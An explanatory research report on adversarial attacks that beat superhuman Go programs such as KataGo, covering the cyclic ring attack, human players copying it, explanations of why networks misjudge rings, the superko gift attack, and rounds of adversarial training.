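Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, with no further training, against Facebook's ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another free Go program. Leela Zero made up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. With these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo at 128 visits, a setting the researchers estimate is already above human level.

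The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). Because it won so few games, its true win rate could be about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF. In a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, the novice who beat the adversary, wrote that it won these games by capturing rings, as it does against KataGo.

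These rates look poor beside the 97.3% the adversary managed against KataGo, but they are far too high for a novice. By the Elo formula given earlier, a player who wins 3.5% of games is

400 × log₁₀(0.965 ÷ 0.035) ≈ 576

points below the opponent. Wang pointed out that someone who did this well against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would be among the best 250 players in the world. ELF is probably stronger than that human.

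A real novice would win far less often than the adversary. Wang and colleagues place GNU Go, an old program several ranks above the adversary, about 2,100 Elo points below a version of AlphaZero that plays roughly like a top professional. A player that far behind would win about one game in 180,000 under the Elo formula, while the adversary won one in 28 against ELF. Elo predictions are unreliable over such large gaps, but not by enough to explain this difference.

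The adversary was also handicapped because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, as modelling the other programs would have taken a lot of extra engineering. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested in the same discussion that other programs' styles might make rings easier or harder to set up, but thought it mattered more that the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

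An adversary trained directly against Leela Zero or ELF might therefore do much better. Timbers and colleagues used a similar training method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of Go games when the copy made 800 visits per move. So the method isn't limited to KataGo, though this result doesn't show that AlphaZero has the same weakness to rings.

### How Pelrine beat the programs

Pelrine is a strong amateur. According to the LessWrong post, he is about 6 dan, comparable to an international master in chess and well below a top professional.

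Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS Go server. It was the strongest bot available there at the time. According to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the bot's ring even in the one game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. A person using the attack therefore also needs enough points on the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

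Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and still won. A professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine needed to build his small inner group. By move 141 he had enclosed the bot's ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved the ring or captured some of his key stones. It did neither, and resigned after move 227.

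More search did not reliably protect the programs. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move, and this KataGo used a newer network that should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary trained against. Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts Pelrine needed, so the wins show that a person can beat the programs at this setting but not how often.

Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, compared with the adversary's 6.1% win rate. The comparison is rough, because the adversary faced about ten times as much search and nine games is a small sample. But it makes sense that a person who understands the idea could adapt to a new opponent more easily than a network that keeps playing as if its opponent will reply like KataGo.

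### Other players and other programs

Go players began working out the attack for themselves once the adversary's games were public. *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, includes two early attempts. One player got KataGo to abandon a large group but lost the game. Another beat a KataGo bot that made 50 playouts per move, which is less search than the researchers think it needs to surpass the best humans.

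Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. They give no win rates for these games.

Some accounts also include Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, but the evidence for it is weaker. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows Golaxy and FineArt misjudging prepared positions that contain rings. As Tony Wang noted, this doesn't prove that a player could reach such a position in a real game. Wu found similar errors when he gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, an independent imitation of AlphaZero.

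| Program | Adversary trained on KataGo | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 14 of 15 against a KGS bot, and a win at 100,000 visits |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% at 40,000 visits | 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits, and a win at 100,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% at 80,000 visits | Wins, but no published rate |
| FineArt | No published test | Wins, but no published rate |
| Sai | No published test | Wins, but no published rate |
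| Golaxy | No published test | No confirmed win, but it misjudges test positions |
| MiniGo | No published test | No confirmed win, but it misjudges test positions |

### Attacking a program without access to it

Keeping a program private does not reliably protect it from the attack. The adversary had to run KataGo's network millions of times to learn the attack, but Pelrine used it on JBXKata005 without seeing that bot's weights or its network's output, and without a large collection of its games.

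Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do the same to a closed program:

1. Download an open program that resembles the target.
2. Train an adversary against it.
3. Study the adversary's games until the general idea is clear.
4. Use that idea against the closed program.

Someone only has to do the second step once. After that, anyone who is good enough at Go can learn the attack from the published games.

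This works only if the two programs share the weakness. Several separately trained Go programs misjudge rings in the same way, but they have similar networks and training. A target built differently might not make the same mistake.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 by playing good Go rather than using the attack, and he had a two-stone handicap in every game.

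Three Korean news reports give the scores: *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) for the first game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) for the second, and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) for the third.

| Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

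The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin thought, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, which lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes, KataGo therefore had at most about 48 minutes to calculate.

羊城晚报 values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up roughly 12 points in one and 5 or 6 in the other. This suggests KataGo would have been the favourite in an even game. These margins measure the gap only roughly, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to stay safe.

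None of these reports attributes Shin's wins to a cyclic attack. In the second game he played a long, well-known opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, which settles a large part of the board early and leaves the opponent less room to catch up. Tony Wang had listed this opening among the older weaknesses of Go programs, but said developers had already dealt with it. In the third game, 观察者网 reports, Shin avoided complicated fights and built up territory. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (2026) also credits this approach. Shin's small winning margins are also consistent with his not using a cyclic attack, since capturing a large ring usually wins by far more.

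Some coverage makes the match sound like an even contest. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap until after its opening. It also begins by saying that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. Shin had won a game two days earlier, and Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years before without a handicap. 천 more carefully says that Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes the two-stone handicap.

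The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win a match by ordinary play, while Pelrine, a strong amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine extra stones and won with the cyclic attack. However, they played different programs. By 2026, KataGo had trained on positions containing rings, so Pelrine's result might be harder to repeat.

### Ke Jie's advice to "play dumb"

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to the Chinese outlet 三言财经, he explained that researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could copy it by playing messy moves and leading the program along. Ke said this works even when the program gets nine handicap stones. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this method.

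三言财经 cites no game in which Ke did this himself, and he was explaining other people's discoveries. Pelrine's published games do support the basic claim, including the part about nine stones. But the attack takes more skill than "playing dumb" suggests, since random bad moves don't beat KataGo when it searches normally. Pelrine's games are too old to show that the attack still works on the best programs of 2026.

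Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible, because programs modelled on AlphaGo's successors share the weakness. But we can't check it, and nobody has published a cyclic attack on the version he played.

### Should anyone call these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players could beat the best ones. Its author originally wrote in the title that Go had been "unsolved", but changed it after readers objected that a game is solved only when perfect play is known, which was never true of Go.

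Another objection was that the humans hadn't really won on their own, because they used a strategy that a computer had found through a lot of training. One commenter imagined training a program on millions of games against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a person used what the program found to beat the real Carlsen, it would be unclear who deserved the credit.

The author replied that players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and that the result still counts. Pelrine couldn't memorise a winning sequence for every position, so he had to learn a general idea and apply it on the board, as people normally do when learning Go. This seems right about who deserves credit for the wins. The stranger part of the Go results is how easily the weakness can be exploited. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player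 could use so easily.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "superhuman". Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman if its estimated rating is higher than any person's. KataGo meets that standard, and Shin's match doesn't change this because he had extra stones and far more time. The post's author wanted a program that people can't beat even when they know its weaknesses, and the KataGo that Pelrine played clearly did not meet that standard.

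"Superhuman in ordinary play" is a fair description of these programs. KataGo's advice is usually worth following, even for a professional, but an amateur who knows how to attack KataGo may still beat it.

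## Why do Go programs misjudge circular groups?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks its network learned a way of counting liberties that works on ordinary groups but fails on groups that loop back on themselves. These rings are so rare in self-play that training did little to correct the mistake. In early 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident that this hypothesis captured the main reason, even if some details were wrong. Later experiments have supported the claim about rarity better than the claim about how the network is built.

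### Counting the same liberty twice

The KataGo networks in the attacks described so far are convolutional. In each layer, a point on the board receives information only from itself and the points right next to it, so information from further away moves about one point per layer.

A group's safety depends on all its liberties, which may be far apart. Wu suggests that the network adds them up by passing running totals along the connected stones in both directions. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of three arrives from the east, a total of four continues west. The stone's own liberties plus the totals arriving from both sides give the number for the whole group.

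In the made-up position below, X has a ring of 20 stones around an O group. The O group has two eyes, so X can never capture it. The ring's only liberties are *a* and *b*.

```
. O O O a O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O b O O O .
```

After five steps, the liberty at *a* has reached the X stone halfway down the right-hand side from above, and the liberty at *b* has reached it from below, so the total is correctly 2. Both liberties also travel the other way round the ring. After 15 steps they reach the stone again from the opposite directions, which raises the total to 4, and then they start a second lap.

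If the X stone halfway down the left side were an O stone, the remaining X stones would still have two liberties. But they would form a bent line, so nothing could travel all the way round.

| Steps | Total with the ring broken | Total with the ring complete |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 | 2 | 6 |
| 35 | 2 | 8 |

O needs only two more moves to capture the ring. A network that computed a total of 8 would rate the ring as safe and not defend it, which is how KataGo behaves in the games it loses.

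To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or how much of the ring a total had already covered. That is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly and a few layers can take in the whole shape.

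### Is the ring really the problem?

Wu checked this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the error went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

Wang and colleagues similarly took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point. Every group kept the same number of liberties and remained alive or dead as before, and the best next moves didn't change. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions completely differently.

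This is strong evidence that the ring causes the error, but weaker evidence that KataGo counts liberties twice. Several facts don't fit the double-counting explanation well.

KataGo's network shouldn't need to count a group's current liberties, since ordinary code counts them and gives it the results, as Wang and colleagues point out. The network may still need totals of its own, because players gain and lose liberties during a fight and the current number doesn't determine who will win. But in that case, it must be miscounting something more complicated than the group's current liberties.

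KataGo's network can combine information from the whole board within a single layer. In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes this as one of his first improvements. This ability helps with questions such as who is ahead, but probably helps less with tracing which stones connect to which.

KataGo also misjudges some rings that have a stone missing. If totals passed only between touching stones, a gap should stop them. Perhaps the network, like human players, treats stones as connected when they could easily be joined, but this is a guess.

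In the same interview, Wu describes a second shortcut that fails on rings. Players usually call an eye false, meaning it won't help the group live, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, the group has two eyes that both look false, yet it lives because the stones on each side of the loop touch both eyes. This mistake would make a program underrate a ring, whereas KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it overrates one. The mistake therefore can't explain those losses, but it does suggest that loops break more than one rule of thumb.

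### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. The layer where they found the clearest signs of it, layer 26, has 256 channels. Each channel is a 19×19 grid of numbers, called activations, with one number for each point on the board. The researchers made two comparisons:

- **One network, two positions.** They ran the KataGo network they had attacked on a position with a ring, and again after a tiny change that broke the ring.
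- **One position, two networks.** They ran the attacked network and a later one on the same ring. The later network had practised on ring positions, a defence that the next section covers.

The same two or three channels at layer 26 stood out in both comparisons, with differences across the whole board. They also stood out in a position the researchers built by hand. The difference was smaller but still visible when the ring was safe anyway. As a check, the researchers changed an unimportant stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and saw nothing unusual in these channels.

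The agreement between the two comparisons is informative because further training could have changed many things, and it had a large effect on the channels that respond to a complete ring. But the researchers tested only a few positions, and they did not alter the channels directly to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The channels may just reflect an earlier error. The two networks already began to differ clearly by about layer 21, and the researchers say that layer 26 may not be where the problem starts.

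The pattern may reflect a signal about who is winning, which misjudging a ring would also change. The differences covered the board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. A liberty count seems less likely, because a count for one group should appear mainly on that group's stones. The researchers don't identify what the channels represent, so this is only one possible reading.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) took another approach to studying KataGo, breaking its value network's estimates down into the effects of particular combinations of stones. It found that relatively few combinations matter, but most involve many stones, which makes them hard for people to interpret. As for rings, Wu said in the 2026 interview that people are "not entirely sure" why networks misjudge them.

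### A Go program without convolution

If convolution causes the error, a program without it should judge rings correctly. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether one would. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every point can take information directly from every other point in a single layer. The program learned only from its own games, using much the same training method as KataGo.

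The new program was strong enough for a fair test. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, comparable to the best professionals. With twice as many visits, it beat one professional, Yilun Yang, and split two games with another, Ryan Li. Li won the first game with the Flying Dagger opening, a weakness that Wu had fixed in KataGo by adding positions by hand. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the second game and lost by four points.

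The program still misjudged rings:

| Opponent | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary, trained only on KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| The same adversary after further training against the new program | 65,536 | 78% |

In one typical game, the further-trained adversary had built a group in the centre by move 49. The program finished surrounding it at move 248 and captured it soon afterwards. The adversary then started a new group in the same space, and by move 283 the program could no longer save its ring. Pelrine also beat the program by hand with a cyclic attack. The program misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

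This result shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, so Wu's account of the network can't be the whole explanation. According to the website, it also rules out convolution as the root cause, but convolution could still make the error worse or easier to learn. A transformer could also learn to count step by step, even though its design doesn't force it to. This one had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper one would judge rings correctly.

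The 2.5% figure doesn't show that transformers offer any protection, because the same adversary also did badly against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two convolutional programs it hadn't trained against either.

### Mixing the two designs

Training two networks on the same games is a better way to measure the effect of their design. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a ten-block convolutional network with a ten-block hybrid that had three transformer blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs.

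The researchers tested the convolutional network and the hybrid on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had trapped KataGo. Each network first predicted who would own the points in the ring at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Each network then played against the adversary from positions that already contained a ring, 720 games in all. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network 70% of the time and against the hybrid 24% of the time.

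That is a large improvement, but the hybrid still judged rings badly. A network that output 0 for every point, indicating complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1. The hybrid's error was slightly higher than that, while the convolutional network gave wrong answers with high confidence.

The hybrid was also better at Go overall. It won 61% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional one, and read ladders much better. This may partly explain its success against the adversary, although a gap that small is unlikely to explain a drop from 70% to 24%. More importantly, the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the hybrid. The vision transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary until the researchers trained the adversary further.

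### KataGo's new transformers

KataGo has moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably making these networks weaker than they should be, and that they were trying to fix the problems.

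Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design alone will protect them. But KataGo's training also includes ring positions, which the vision transformer's did not, so if the new networks resist the attack, it will be hard to tell how much the design contributed.

### Rare shapes, self-play, or neural networks in general?

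The best-supported part of the explanation is that rings are rare. After KataGo's training began using ring positions as the starting point for a few tenths of a percent of its games, its judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. If the network had been unable to learn about rings, extra examples would not have helped.

Vulnerable rings are rare, but KataGo had played more than 50 million games by the time of the attack. If such a ring appeared in only one game in 100,000, it would still have appeared in more than 500 games, which is far more examples than a person needs to understand the idea.

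Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because it could hide the error even in games where rings appear. If one copy of a program wrongly rates a ring as safe, the other does too, and is unlikely to spend 100 moves surrounding it. The ring survives, the program wins as expected, and the result seems to confirm that the ring was safe.

The hybrid experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the error, though. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had learned from human games and was still confidently wrong about rings. It was much smaller than KataGo's best networks, so it may have been wrong for other reasons too. But rings are also rare in human games, so we would expect this failure if rarity causes the error. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same network on equal numbers of rings, one through self-play and the other through games between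 varied opponents, and then train an adversary against each.

The broadest explanation is that neural networks learn rules that fit common cases and apply them wrongly to unusual ones. This fits all the evidence but is hard to disprove, because it gives no way to predict which shapes will cause trouble. The main evidence for it is how slowly the networks improve. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that people can often grasp the idea of a ring after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

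Circular groups differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in how many liberties they have and share, and in whether they contain an eye. The inner group may be alive, dead or undecided, and a ko may affect the result. Ten such features with three possibilities each (invented numbers) would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of circular group. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but some combinations still defeat it, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

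## Can Go programs be trained to resist the attacks?

Training can stop a Go program from losing to a particular adversary, usually with little downside. But each time researchers have trained a new adversary against the improved program, they have found another way to beat it. The defences made some attacks harder, and several of the new adversaries failed when the program searched deeply.

Adversarial training aims to make a Go program resist known attacks by having it practise against them or on positions taken from them. KataGo's training has included a small amount of this since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting networks, then tried a more thorough version of the training.

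### Three kinds of robustness

Some sequence of moves probably beats even a very strong Go program, so Tseng and colleagues set three standards that an imperfect program could meet.

Under the human standard, a program should not lose through blunders that a person would avoid. The test involves a hypothetical observer who can see how the game will turn out and may hand a few of the program's moves to a human of ordinary skill. The program fails if the human would consistently and deliberately turn the loss into a win. The observer chooses which moves to hand over because a person who plays worse than KataGo on nearly every move can't be expected to know which ones to overrule. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky rescues, such as when a beginner wastes moves capturing dead stones and happens to save the ring.

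Another standard is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the program it attacks. Nobody can measure this minimum directly, but the computation used to train any successful adversary is an upper bound. Repeating the program's entire training also gives an upper bound, because it would produce an equally strong player that wins half the games. An attack is only interesting if it takes much less computation than that.

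The last standard is that a robust program should be able to overcome an attack by searching more, so its win rate should climb quickly as it makes more visits. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues played each program against a copy of itself that always made 512 visits. If the program needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search helps less than it should.

Every defended program failed the human standard because it lost to cyclic attacks that an amateur could almost always stop by capturing the adversary's small inner group before the ring ran out of liberties. The strongest adversaries needed far less training than KataGo, and giving the defended programs more search overcame these adversaries more slowly than it overcame the 512-visit copy.

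### Practising on prepared positions

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began by writing out positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo then played both sides from these positions, which ordinary self-play seldom reaches. If the game starts with the ring of stones nearly surrounded, search can find the capture, and the game's result corrects the value network.

At first only 0.08% of self-play games started this way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo already used the same technique for other rare situations, and by late 2023 about 14% of its games started from specially chosen positions.

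Adversarial training worked well against the original cyclic adversary, which had won all 1,000 games against the 2022 network playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website, reports that a network from May 2023, also playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the same adversary.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network. The adversary moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and began to win again. They did much the same with two later networks.

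| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before practice on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

The shares include all the training each adversary inherited from earlier ones. The original adversary's share is 10% here, not 14% as in the earlier section, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

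Each row involves a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the rising win rates since 2023 don't show that KataGo got worse at handling rings. The May 2023 result at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits was winning only 3%. The researchers then took the adversary they had used against the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. The adversary was still improving, but the researchers stopped because training against deep search takes a lot of computation.

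### Did the practice make KataGo any safer?

Training against the attacks probably made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 82% of games against the 2022 network even when KataGo made a million visits per move. The best adversary against the May 2024 network won 56% when KataGo made about a fifteenth as many visits. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied it more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many of the other shapes from working.

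People still managed to use the new attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reproduced two of them against the December 2023 network.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the attack with the fixed inner shape work against KataGo at 512 visits per move. He succeeded by disguising the last threat with a move that both threatened to capture a valuable tail of stones and took a liberty from the ring. KataGo gave up the tail, then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring.

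By contrast, the attack with larger rings worked on his third attempt, even though KataGo was making 4,096 visits. Both attacks were against the same network, so the 20 failures with the other attack are better evidence of how hard it is to copy than of how well KataGo had learned to defend itself.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on the cyclic attack, hoping it would find something new. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that this network is stronger than any human with only 64 visits.

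The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a player from recreating an earlier position. In this simplified version, the adversary has a dead group with one eye and needs a second. The points *a*, *b* and *c* lie in a row, with *a* and *b* between the adversary's stones and *c* next to KataGo's.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Empty | KataGo | Empty |
| KataGo plays *a* | KataGo | KataGo | Empty |
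| Adversary plays *c* and captures two stones | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| KataGo would like to play *b* and capture one | Empty | KataGo | Empty |

KataGo's stone at *b* stops the adversary from making its second eye. The adversary can't capture that stone by playing at *c*, because a stone there would have no liberties and KataGo's stone would still have a liberty at *a*. KataGo only has to leave the position alone.

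Instead it plays at *a*, which leaves its two stones with a single liberty at *c*. The adversary plays there and captures both. KataGo could now capture the stone at *c* by playing at *b*, but the last row of the table is the same as the first, so positional superko forbids the move and KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary then plays at *b*, *a* becomes its second eye, and the whole group comes back to life.

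The recapture would be legal under the ordinary ko rule, which only forbids recreating the position from just before the opponent's last move, because the repeated position is older than that. It would also be legal under situational superko, because the adversary would be next to move this time instead of KataGo. Positional superko forbids the recapture, but KataGo could still escape by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer. That exchange would change the board and make the recapture legal, so the attack works best when KataGo has few such threats.

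In one game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, which was still harmless. The adversary made its first eye at move 263, and KataGo's gift at move 344 saved a large adversary group that should have died. KataGo was still ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost.

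### Why KataGo gives the stones away

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because giving the stones away gains KataGo nothing even if the recapture is legal. KataGo also trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves they forbid. However, that input can't mark the recapture in time to prevent the mistake, since the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given the stones away and the adversary has taken them.

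Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' forum post about this work. The choice of superko rule almost never affects which move is best. Shapes like the one in the gift attack come up fairly often in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, so superko doesn't apply and the gift is harmless. Wu thinks the network learned that the shape is safe and failed to learn the rare exception.

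Wu also checked the network's output directly and found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, even though the rule decides who wins. This is good evidence that the network doesn't take superko into account here. Wu describes his explanation of why it never learned to as his best guess.

The explanation resembles the one for rings, since the network again applies a rule of thumb to a rare position where the rule fails. But the gift mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it much more easily. The adversary's win rate fell sharply when KataGo made more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine could make the attack work only when KataGo made a single visit. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the gift. He thinks KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but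 not enough to find what follows, and that a person can't easily control this balance.

A cyclic attack has no such limit, because the adversary can make KataGo's fatal mistake come many moves before the capture.

Wu also fixed this weakness by adding gift positions to KataGo's training. The gift adversary then won none of more than 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Training on ring positions probably hadn't caused the weakness, since Wu found that older networks misjudged the same gift positions.

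### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added positions whenever someone reported a new attack. Tseng and colleagues wanted to find and fix the attacks before anyone else could use them, so they trained attackers and defenders in turn. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and then repeated two steps:

1. **Train the defender.** The program plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. Training stops when it no longer improves against the adversary.
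2. **Train the attacker.** The researchers freeze the defender and train the adversary further against it. They stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computing budget.

The self-play games keep the program good at ordinary Go. In earlier trials, too few often weakened its general play, and too many slowed its progress against the adversary. The researchers settled on taking about 90% of the training data from self-play. That meant making 82% of the games self-play, because a self-play game supplies moves from both players, while a game against the adversary supplies only the defender's.

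Each new defender quickly learned to beat its training adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. But defenders rarely won every game, even though each adversary was a weak player that relied on one strategy.

The adversaries kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack. One built a very large group inside the ring. Some later adversaries first claimed an area, then let the defender enter it and cut off the inner group. Others used kos inside the ring, and the last adversary built a small diamond of four stones. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is the same in every case, but the programs had to learn the variations largely one by one.

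The training slightly reduced the final defender's general strength. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo and lost 66% of their games, though it was still far above human level.

### Testing the final defender

The researchers then attacked the final defender with three adversaries. One was the last adversary from the loop, which had trained through all nine rounds. The other two had never played any of the intermediate defenders, so they were more like an outside attacker with access only to the finished program.

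| Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary from the loop | Not listed | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | 81% | 4% | Not listed | 5% |
| "Stalling" adversary | 91% | 5% | Not listed | 9% |

A group is in atari when it has one liberty left, so the opponent could capture it on the next move. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, on the project's website, the adversary gets the defender to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These joints are normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary then threatens to split a joint. The defender could capture one of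 the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead. This fills its last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the entire ring.

The stalling adversary passes on its first few moves, then carries out a fairly conventional cyclic attack. When it plays Black, it depends on a KataGo setting that stops White from passing in reply and winning on komi. Changing the setting would defeat this version, but Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the other setting would have produced a different attack.

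Both adversaries made 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defender's 512, but the extra search doesn't explain their success. Even without search, the atari adversary won 13% of games against the defender at 512 visits.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best sign that the defence had some effect. Unlike the original adversary, the atari and stalling adversaries stopped improving before they could beat deep search. But the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before its sudden breakthrough, so more training might have produced another one. The last adversary from the loop still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512.

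Failed attacks also made some defenders within the loop look more robust than they were. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their defenders, but the last adversary later beat all of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

### What each side paid

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

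| Round | Training the defender (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| All nine | 282 | 5,114 |

The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the researchers chose when to stop each run and sometimes wasted computation. In round four, they probably could have saved 420 GPU-days by starting the adversary against a defender with very little search. In round one, the defender's win rate levelled off after 14 of its 61 GPU-days. But the difference is so large that it would remain after corrections of this size.

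Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers seem to have the advantage, even though attackers used far more compute than defenders in every round. Part of the explanation is that a defender who wants to fix weaknesses in advance has to find them first, and so needs compute for both the attacks and the defenses, while an outside attacker needs only one attack that works.

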